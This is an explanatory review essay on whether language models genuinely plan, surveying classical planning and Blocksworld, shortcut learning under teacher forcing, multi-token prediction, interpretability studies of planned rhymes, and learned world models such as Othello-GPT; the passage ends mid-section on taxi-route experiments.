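# Do chain-of-thought prompting, task decomposition and tool use let language models plan?

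## What planning is and what it would mean only to simulate it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs which choose sequences of actions to reach a goal. The field is decades older than large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, but the two now overlap. A language model asked how to move an office or repair a piece of software will write out numbered steps. Developers have tried to improve those steps by prompting the model to reason in writing, running it in a loop that splits the goal into tasks, and connecting it to other programs.

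Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to planning. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) concluded that language models were not well suited to plan on their own. Scores have since risen so much that in 2026 the best model solved more competition planning tasks than leading classical planners, the search programs built for that job. But much of the dispute is about how a system arrives at its plans, which scores do not show.

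Planning means choosing a course of action by predicting what actions would do, comparing alternatives and checking the result against a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that leads from the starting state to the goal. A person can easily produce a plan without planning, by copying one that someone else made.

### States, actions and goals

Aghzal and colleagues define a planning problem as Cao, Men and colleagues (2025) do in *Large Language Models for Planning*. It consists of a set S of states the world can be in, a set A of actions, a starting state s₀, a set G of goal states, and a transition function T that gives the next state for any state and action. A solution is a list of actions a₀, a₁, … that leads from s₀ to a state in G, with sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) at each step. Whatever part of a system computes T, exactly or roughly, is its world model.

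For any problem of real size, T is far too large to write out as a table. The usual shortcut comes from a robot-planning program at the Stanford Research Institute, which *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described while it was still being built. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. Any fact on neither list stays as it was. This convention deals with the frame problem. An earlier system based on theorem proving needed special axioms even to establish that boxes stay put when a robot crosses a room.

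Nilsson and Fikes also distinguished executing an action, which makes the robot move, from applying it, which means computing what the world would look like if the robot did. Planning consists of applying actions. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) still describes actions by their preconditions and effects, and it has been the standard notation of the International Planning Competition since 1998, according to *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024).

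The most popular test domain in the field is Blocksworld. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) analyses a version in which the blocks are all the same size and the table has room for all of them. A block sits either on the table or on one other block, and it is clear if nothing sits on it. The only move is to take one clear block and put it on the table or on another clear block.

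Some versions split that move into picking up and putting down. *Tutorial 4*, a set of teaching notes from Edinburgh by Bundy and Zimmer, defines the action Unstack(x, y), which lifts block x off block y. Its preconditions are that x is on y, x is clear and the robot's hand is empty. The action adds two facts, that the hand holds x and that y is clear, and deletes all three preconditions.

### The Sussman anomaly

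A problem with only three blocks can show why planning is more than listing the obvious steps. The best-known example is named after Gerald Sussman, who made it famous in the 1970s, though Gupta and Nau credit the problem to Allen Brown.

```
Start            Goal

                  A
 C                B
 A   B            C
```

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C. A natural approach is to achieve one part and then the other. Suppose the planner begins with A on B. C is in the way, so it moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now B has to go onto C, but A is on top of B, so the planner has to take A off again, which undoes the first part of the goal.

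Suppose the planner starts by putting B on C instead. Both blocks are clear, so this takes one move and leaves a tower with B on top, C in the middle and A at the bottom. The planner cannot move A until it takes B off C, which again undoes the finished part. Each of the two plans is correct by itself, but they interfere in either order.

The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. In the version Bundy and Zimmer use, lifting a block and setting it down are separate steps, so there are six: lift C off A, set it on the table, lift B, set it on C, lift A, set it on B. The six steps start with the first half of the plan for A on B, then carry out the whole plan for B on C, and then finish the plan for A on B. Bundy and Zimmer point out that STRIPS could not find interleaved plans like this. One remedy was to order the subgoals later. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The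 Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, represented a plan as a partial ordering, in which two actions stay unordered until there is a reason to put one before the other.

The early programs could solve the anomaly, but only inefficiently. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, gives the best plan they could produce: B onto C, B back to the table, C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. This plan reaches the goal in five moves, but the first two are wasted. Nau comments that the anomaly would not matter to someone who did not care how good the plan was.

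Planning researchers distinguish these aims. An optimal planner guarantees a plan of the lowest possible cost, while a satisficing planner looks for a good plan without that guarantee. The 2023 competition scored satisficing planners by dividing the cost of a reference plan by the cost of the plan found, so the five-move solution would have earned 3/5, or 0.6. It would have earned nothing in the optimal division. A third division, called agile, scored planners only on how quickly they found a plan.

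In Blocksworld, finding some plan is much easier than finding the shortest one. Gupta and Nau show that you can find a plan by putting every block on the table and then rebuilding the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most 2m moves for m blocks. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case.

Despite its interference, the anomaly is surprisingly easy. A simple rule solves it without comparing anything: if a clear block can go straight to its final place, move it there. C goes on the table, then B on C, then A on B. The hard cases are hard because they contain what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is A on D and B on C. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them has to be put on the table first. When many deadlocks overlap, it matters which block is put there. In one of their examples,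 a certain move breaks three deadlocks at once and looks like the best choice, yet every plan that includes it needs at least 16 moves, and 15 are enough without it.

A correct answer to the Sussman anomaly is therefore weak evidence that a system plans, because the system could also get it by following a fixed rule or remembering a textbook. Passing a test that accepts every valid Blocksworld plan is weak evidence too, because putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal stacks always works.

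### Four parts of planning

To work through the anomaly by looking ahead, a planner must predict the consequences of each action, such as that A becomes clear when C leaves it and that C stops being clear when B lands on it. It must also consider what follows from starting with A, with B or with C, and check that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and that the plan reaches the goal. Chess players look ahead in much the same way. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes them as generating candidate moves, imagining the replies and the replies to those, evaluating the resulting positions, and then choosing.

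The remaining part, revising, is needed only once the plan is being carried out. If the robot's gripper slips and C lands on B instead of on the table, the next step, picking up B, is no longer possible. A system that compares the observed state with the one it predicted can plan again from the new state. Cao and colleagues call this closed-loop planning, in which the system chooses each action based on the states observed so far. In open-loop planning, it fixes the whole sequence from the starting state. Standard Blocksworld tests have no slips or hidden facts, so they do not test revision, which an agent working on live websites needs constantly.

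A system can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, and asking whether such a system "can plan" hides the difference. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which language models chose the right action far more often when they received the true outcome of each candidate. When they had to rely on a prompted model's predictions, they could do worse than with no simulation at all. Prediction was the weak part in those experiments, while the choosing was comparatively sound.

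### Recall, habit and the use of memory

Two other processes can produce the same actions as planning. The simpler is recall. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes HACKER, a program that kept a library of procedures indexed by the type of problem each one solved. Given a new problem, HACKER tried a stored procedure first and wrote a new one only if none applied. It could then add the new procedure to the library. Someone who saw only the finished procedure could not tell whether HACKER had just written it or retrieved it.

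Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with habits and devised a test for it, which *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes. An experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, makes the food unpalatable, then offers the lever again without delivering any food. If the animal presses because it expects that particular food, it presses less. If the pressing has become a habit, it continues as before. Animals tend to pass the test after moderate training and fail it after very long training.

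Computer scientists make a matching distinction between model-based and model-free choice. A model-based system searches a tree of possible futures built from a learned model of the environment. A model-free system stores a value for each action, learned from past rewards, and picks actions with high values. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, using stored values takes little computation, but the values cannot adjust to a change in the environment until the system has experienced the consequences.

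Researchers can mistake habit for planning even in careful experiments. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) warn that heavily trained animals may learn to recognise the few configurations a task can take and attach a habit to each. To guard against this, they ran mice through mazes on a six-by-six grid of towers, with a new start and goal on every trial. In many places the shortest route led away from the goal at first. Over 59,651 runs the mice strongly favoured the shortest path, and on the last two mazes they chose well above chance on the first day. The same concern applies to language models, because their training text contains many standard puzzles with their solutions.

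Planners can use memory too. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with how far ahead one looks, so no planner can examine them all. The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* expands the parts of the decision tree where more thought is most likely to help, and uses stored values for the rest. Strong chess players still look ahead even though, according to one leading theory, they remember many typical configurations of pieces, each linked to typical moves. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that players of a simpler board game searched deeper as they improved. Evidence that a language model draws on remembered patterns therefore does not prove that it fails to plan. Researchers need to show whether prediction and comparison add anything to the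 memory.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the tokens so far and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A simple program picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that came next in a huge body of text. Later stages make the model more likely to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

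Nothing in this loop is labelled as a state, an action or a goal. Cao and colleagues formalize open-loop planning by a language model as choosing the most probable action sequence given the starting state. Their formula does not include the transition function T. Aghzal and colleagues note that the model has to simulate the intermediate states implicitly. The argument over learned world models is about whether training gives the network something that functions as T.

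Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write intermediate steps before its answer, so that later tokens can build on earlier ones. Task decomposition splits a goal into smaller tasks that are handled separately, usually under a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly and stores the results. Subtasks that make sense separately can still interfere with each other, as in the Sussman anomaly. Tool use lets the model call other programs, including planners. In LLM+P, a system Cao and colleagues describe, the language model translates a problem into PDDL, a classical planner solves it, and the model translates the solution back into English.

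### Two different charges

The complaint that such systems "only simulate planning" can mean two things, which call for different evidence. The imitation charge is that the system produces text in the shape of a plan while nothing in it predicts, compares or checks. A model that recites the three-move answer to the anomaly from memory would fit this charge. The outsourcing charge is that the real planning happens outside the network. LLM+P is a clear example, since a search program finds the plan and the language model acts as a translator.

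If the imitation charge is right, plans should go wrong on problems that don't resemble familiar ones. The outsourcing charge could be right even if the plans are excellent, because it concerns what deserves credit for them. A similar dispute arises in the planning competition, where some entries are portfolios that run several planners. Taitler and colleagues report the complaint that a portfolio can beat one of its own components even when that component does most of the planning. Some people would not count outsourcing as a fault, depending on where they think planning has to happen. The model's written steps are hard to classify as inside or outside the model, because the network produces them but then takes them back as input.

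Larger problems help test whether a model is planning or only imitating planning. Three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, but ten can be arranged in about 59 million, which gives too many pairs of starts and goals for a model to have memorised a solution to each. Success at that size rules out plain recall, but the model could still be following a fixed rule, such as putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks. To rule that out as well, a tester has to ask for the shortest plans or use a domain where no such rule works. Failure is harder to interpret, because genuine search also takes more computation as problems grow.

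Obfuscating names is another way to test the same charge. The tester replaces words such as "block" and "stack" with random strings but leaves the preconditions and effects alone. This roughly reverses the lever experiment, which kept the cue and changed the outcome. A classical planner returns the same plan with the names swapped. If a language model's score falls sharply, it was relying on the words. This doesn't show that the model never plans, because familiar words would also help a planner that makes good use of memory.

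Both of these tests look only at answers. To find out what produces an answer, researchers can alter the network's activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass, or edit the written steps and see whether the final answer changes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses two criteria, future-token encoding and precursor influence. Roughly, the network must represent a token it has not yet written, and that representation must affect the tokens leading up to it. By this standard Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others, with no clear rule behind the difference. Sometimes it planned towards a wrong answer, which shows that wrong answers can come from bad planning as well as from a lack of planning. However, choosing a later word in advance involves much less than predicting what actions would do.

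The natural way to test the charge that an outside component does the planning is to remove that component. If LLM+P loses its classical planner and the language model has to write the plan alone, the difference in score is a first estimate of what the planner contributed. This can mislead, because removing a component often removes other things too, such as extra text or extra attempts. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* uses a tighter design for agents that look ahead before they act. It keeps the planner fixed and replaces only the content of the lookahead, which separates the value of the predicted state from the value of having one more description of each option.

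## Planning ahead inside the network

To judge what prompting, task decomposition and tools add, we need to know how much planning a network does before it writes anything. Researchers call this latent planning because it happens in the network's activations and never appears in the text. They have looked for it in small networks trained on route-finding puzzles and in large language models writing rhymes.

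### Why next-token training can teach a shortcut

Picking one token at a time does not in itself prevent a system from planning, because you can write any probability distribution over whole answers as a product of next-token probabilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) make this point in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* in response to a popular argument that such systems cannot plan. Critics often reply that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains at least one mistake more than 86% of the time. But a model that is right 99% of the time at every step has learned the task well, and a program that catches mistakes and goes back could correct its plans. Bachmann and Nagarajan worry that training may never produce a model that accurate in the first place.

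Developers train language models by teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each token of a correct answer with the earlier correct tokens in its input. In use, the earlier answer tokens are ones the model wrote itself. To show what can go wrong, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle on a star-shaped graph, where several arms lead out from one starting node and the goal is the end of one arm.

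```
      3 → 8 → 5
    /
  7
    \
      2 → 9 → 4

Start: 7    Goal: 4    Answer: 7, 2, 9, 4
```

The network receives the connections in shuffled order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write out the path. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal. The only connection into 4 comes from 9, and the only connection into 9 comes from 2, so the first move is to 2.

Teacher forcing gives the network an easier way to get most of the tokens right. When it has to predict 9, its input already contains the correct node 2, so it only needs to find the connection that starts there. It can predict 4 the same way once 9 is in the input. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its coach.

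The trick fails only at the first move, where more than one connection leaves the start. To get that move right, the network has to learn the backward method, and only one token per puzzle now guides it. A version of the method with a single wrong step does no better than chance, so the training signal doesn't show that it is close. With c candidate operations and a path of l steps, the search covers cˡ combinations, which is 100,000 for 10 operations and 5 steps.

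The experiments used two transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The networks trained on 200,000 puzzles until they fitted them all perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, the same as guessing an arm. When the experimenters inserted a randomly chosen first node into the answer, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

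Two changes to the training supported the diagnosis. When the networks had to write the path from goal to start, even those trained from scratch learned the task. The second change replaced the revealed part of the answer with filler tokens, so the networks had to work out the whole path from the puzzle alone. They then could not fit most puzzles even in training. On some of the easier ones, however, the networks learned the first move, and one network learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as it would if it worked backwards.

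So the networks could represent a solution, but ordinary training did not lead them to it. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) still leaves open whether standard models can learn this task by teacher forcing.

### A map with gaps

Each star puzzle uses a new graph, but Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, trained small transformers on routes through one fixed graph, so that a network could store the map in its weights. A good route-finder needs an adjacency table, which records which nodes connect directly, and a reachability table, which records which nodes can lead to which targets. At each step, it moves to any neighbour from which the target is reachable.

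Wang and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer can follow this rule, and they found rough copies of both tables in the weights of trained models. In their simplified model, the probability of moving from node i to node k on the way to target j is proportional to exp(M(i,k) + V(j,k)), where M holds the learned adjacency information and V the learned reachability information.

If some training routes go from A to B and others from B to C, but none go from A to C, the reachability table does not record that A can reach C. This is because the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each move occurred in the training routes, and joining separate routes would mean departing from those frequencies.

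A network that finds paths this way uses the goal but doesn't work out what would follow from each move. Its reachability table is more like the stored values of a model-free system. It marks a node as good for a target because past routes to that target went through it.

### Training on several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the training objective by adding outputs that use the same input to predict the token after next, and sometimes later ones. The trained model can still write one token at a time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used this method for its V3 model.

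In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token prediction on star graphs with two arms of five nodes each. Ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy, the rate for guessing, however many examples they added. Training the network to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. At the start, the network then has to predict the second move before the first is in its input, so it can't simply follow the arm along.

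Huang and colleagues also analysed a two-layer network on a miniature version of the puzzle. With the extra prediction, the network learns to reason backwards from the goal. Its first layer attends to the goal, and its second layer finds the node that connects to it. An eight-layer network trained on larger graphs showed the same pattern.

Blocking the shortcut cannot fully explain the benefit of multi-token training, because the method also did better in most settings on binary trees, where the route forks at every step and the shortcut is useless. The benefit on other tasks varied widely. In Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. In 3-SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

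In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested the method on fixed maps like those in *ALPINE*. Suppose the network has learned that B leads to the target and that A connects to B. If it then gives B too low a probability when predicting two moves ahead, the correction also strengthens its association between A and the target, which can fill a gap in the reachability table. The improved version in the table below has a larger module for predicting two moves ahead, and during training it also receives the true next node when making that prediction.

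| Steps from the start to a node already seen on a route to the target | Next token only | Two tokens, basic | Two tokens, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 92.0% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

The gaps shrink, but even the improved network fails on most of the hardest routes. Predicting more tokens ahead does not always help. With the basic design, predicting three tokens gave 62.2% on the two-step routes, slightly worse than ordinary training. On Blocksworld, which Zhong and colleagues treated as a fixed map of block arrangements, the improved version reached 85.7% with the largest training set, compared with 77.9% for ordinary training and 76.3% for the basic two-token version.

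Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, report gains on mazes and Sudoku from another change to training, in which the network runs several steps ahead in its activations before it outputs a token. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that a model can score better while relying on shortcuts that bypass the rules of its environment.

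### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning in large language models, because the last word of a line has to satisfy a constraint set much earlier. A model could improvise, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues expected to find improvisation when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

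Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how the model produced the last word, they built a stand-in that replaces much of its internal activity with 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit".

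Important steps happened at the line break, before the model began the second line. The final "it" had activated features for the rhyming sound, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Tracing through a stand-in model yields only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by changing activity in the real model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". Suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green", taken from another poem, also changed the likely last word. Making the same change at any other position in the text had no effect.

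The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features fed into features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the middle of the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line on that word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the silver moon, injecting "green" changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Some lines led up to the injected word less well, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a couplet about a bot named Claude.

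Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or their stand-in for it had no features for the planned words. They also say that their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it does not show how often Haiku does so.

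### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, drew on the Haiku experiment for a stricter definition. On their account, a model plans a word only if it has an internal representation of that word which meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce the word later on, beyond the very next token.
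- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make room for the planned one.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be active at "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". That would satisfy only the forward condition, because the model would probably write "is" next whatever the capital was called.

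Their simplest test requires a model to anticipate just one word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it should write "an", because "accountant" will follow. They tested five Qwen-3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All five did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. When it was "an", the two smallest were always wrong, the middle two were right some of the time, and the largest was right in over 80% of cases. The smaller models sometimes chose the wrong word even when they could work out what should come next. In a similar test, they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

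Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, amplifying these features fivefold made "an" much more likely, including in the middle-sized models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write anyway. The network might store "an accountant" as a single unit, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears with phrases such as "is 1 dog left", which are unlikely to be stored whole.

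Couplets gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but the larger models wrote most of the second line with little sign of a planned ending. Near the end of the line, they used attention to copy the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers changed the sound represented there, the larger models rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, which satisfies the forward condition. The middle of the line changed too, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. A model steered towards that rhyme was about as likely to reach it from the original line as from the one it had written under steering. The exceptions were mostly short phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was active a few words early.

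Teacher forcing may be part of the reason. During training, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" finds the correct "an" in its input anyway, so training penalizes the failure only slightly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own bad choices.

### Information that is present and information that is used

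Much of the earlier evidence for latent planning came from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary language models contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one, and presents a method that uses it to generate several tokens at once. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 also has predictable future tokens, even though it has nothing to plan. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

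Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how much this matters by running probes and interventions on the same models, drawn from three open families, Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break, probes at the break did far better. This signal grew with model size in all three families.

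In the intervention, the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a run with a different rhyme into the current run and counted how often the output switched to that rhyme. The rate peaked at 0.63 in Gemma-3-27B (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because the test used only five pairs of prompts. The effect was close to zero in every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes could detect the rhyme at the line break. Those models kept using the last word of the first line instead of a copy of the rhyme at the line break.

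In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from that last word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, account for about 90% of the transfer. This mechanism stores a rhyme, but the test measures only whether the ending changes, not whether the rest of the line prepares for it.

### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *What's the Plan?*, concluding that latent planning is universal, even in models with only 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models by adding the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. Adding this difference at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23. At the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits what Ma and Rui found.

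The disagreement is about backward planning. Maar and colleagues gave models the second line of a couplet, without the first line or the second line's last word, and asked them to complete it. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have made that word more likely. Steering the models towards a different answer to a question also changed their choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 cases.

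Their couplet test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's. It measures only whether a line favours its own rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen's compares two lines when the model is already strongly pushed towards the new rhyme. That push could easily hide a small contribution from the wording. The results are also compatible if most of the preparation happens in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads that matter mainly towards the end of the line.

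*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* adds a clear negative case. Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met the criteria for planning. Features for the sound and for the idea of compulsion in "had to grab" combined only at the final word. But these criteria require a representation of one particular future word, whereas Maar and colleagues steered towards a whole family of rhymes. The criteria could therefore miss a model that favours a sound without having chosen a word.

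In one of the programming tasks where Gemma-2-2B did plan, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma after the list's name. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Gemma-2-2B could already plan this way before it was trained to follow instructions, but less well. Maar and colleagues also found stronger signs of planning after such training.

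### From a rhyme to a plan

Choosing a rhyme in advance has some features of planning. The goal exists before the words that lead to it, and sometimes those words adapt to it. Haiku even had two candidate rhymes active at once. However, none of these experiments shows a model predicting what would follow from each candidate and choosing on that basis.

A line of verse also leaves more room for error than the Sussman anomaly, since many different sequences of words can end in "rabbit" and an early word rarely makes that ending impossible. To solve the Sussman anomaly, a network would have to represent several moves in the right order. Representing only the final move, A onto B, as Haiku represented "rabbit", would not be enough to determine the first move. The star-graph networks come closer to this, since they trace a path back through connected steps, but they were trained only on that task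 and usually needed a special training objective.

Larger models may well do more planning internally. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning more than one token ahead was rare even at 14 billion parameters, but both kinds of planning improved with size. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than any of those tested here. But a single forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation, which is one reason to let a model write its steps down. Planning with blocks also requires a network to keep track of how each move changes their arrangement, while planning a rhyme involves no such tracking.

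## Whether the network contains a model of the world

To plan with blocks, a network needs something that works like the transition function T, which gives the next state for any state and action. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that no system can plan without a predictive model of the world, and that training on text does not produce one.

### LeCun's argument

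In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an architecture for autonomous agents with a predictive world model at its centre. In slides by LeCun (2023), a perception module estimates the current state, the world model predicts future states, a cost module computes the agent's "discomfort" in them, and an actor looks for the best sequence of actions. This is planning much as in STRIPS, except that the agent learns how actions work instead of receiving a list of preconditions and effects. LeCun (2024) listed world models, common sense and hierarchical planning among the things current AI lacks, and remarked that any house cat can plan complex actions. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI.

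LeCun's latest version of the argument compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child receives through sight. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported the calculation in November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or a little under 100 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, so the child has received about 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

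The calculation measures the amount of data, not how much a system can learn from it. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while people who write things down have already picked out what seemed important. People blind from birth also learn to plan, with far less sensory data.

LeCun himself limits the claim. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. His example was driving, which a teenager learns in a few hours of practice. Blocksworld is more like programming than driving, since its rules fit into a few lines of text. A language model might learn how a world like that works even if LeCun is right about robots.

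### Three meanings of "world model"

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous and notes that researchers have applied it to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system. In studies of language models, the term usually means one of three things.

A state record is information in the network about how things are now, for example that C is on A. A transition rule gives the result of an action, for example that moving C to the table leaves A clear. A consistent map is a set of transition rules that agree with each other across the whole world, so that two routes to the same arrangement lead to the same predictions afterwards. A system with a consistent map can handle a detour, because its predictions depend only on where it has ended up.

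Planning requires at least a transition rule, which gives the next state that follows from the current state and an action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "world model" for models that predict the next state, which an agent could use to plan, and excludes representations of the current state alone. But much of the best-known evidence for world models in networks is about representations of the current state.

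### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. It received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. A model trained without any games that had a certain opening did nearly as well when tested on those games, so its accuracy did not come simply from memorising games.

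Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of about 1.7%, compared with about a quarter for a network with random weights. The researchers then altered the activations to change the colour of a disc in the network's record of the board. The network's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board, even for arrangements that no real game could produce. The network therefore uses this record to predict moves.

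Later studies have supported the result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a simpler, linear probe also works if it distinguishes "mine" from "theirs" instead of black from white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

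How the network computes the board is less clear. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argues that the network combines many narrow rules, each for a particular move and a few neighbouring squares, instead of using one general procedure for flipping discs. These rules could still be very accurate in ordinary games.

The network has to compute which discs each past move flipped, so it applies the rules of Othello in some form. But all of these moves are in its input. To plan, it would have to apply the rules to moves that nobody has made yet.

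### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found something closer to this in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). Leela normally combines its network with a search program, but the researchers studied the network alone as it chose a move in one forward pass. They used puzzles in which the right first move depends on a follow-up after the opponent's reply. Corrupting the activations for the square where the follow-up would land damaged the choice of first move unusually badly. A probe could predict the follow-up from the activations with 92% accuracy.

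*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though this depended heavily on the position. It also found evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which the rhyme experiments did not show.

Leela's network is not a language model. It receives the board position as input rather than reconstructing it from a list of moves, and its developers trained it to match the results of a search program. Its example shows that a transformer can look a few moves ahead in one forward pass, but training to predict text may do much less to develop that ability.

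### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn a consistent map. They trained the models on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave valid directions for new trips, and a probe could usually identify from their activations the intersection the route had reached.

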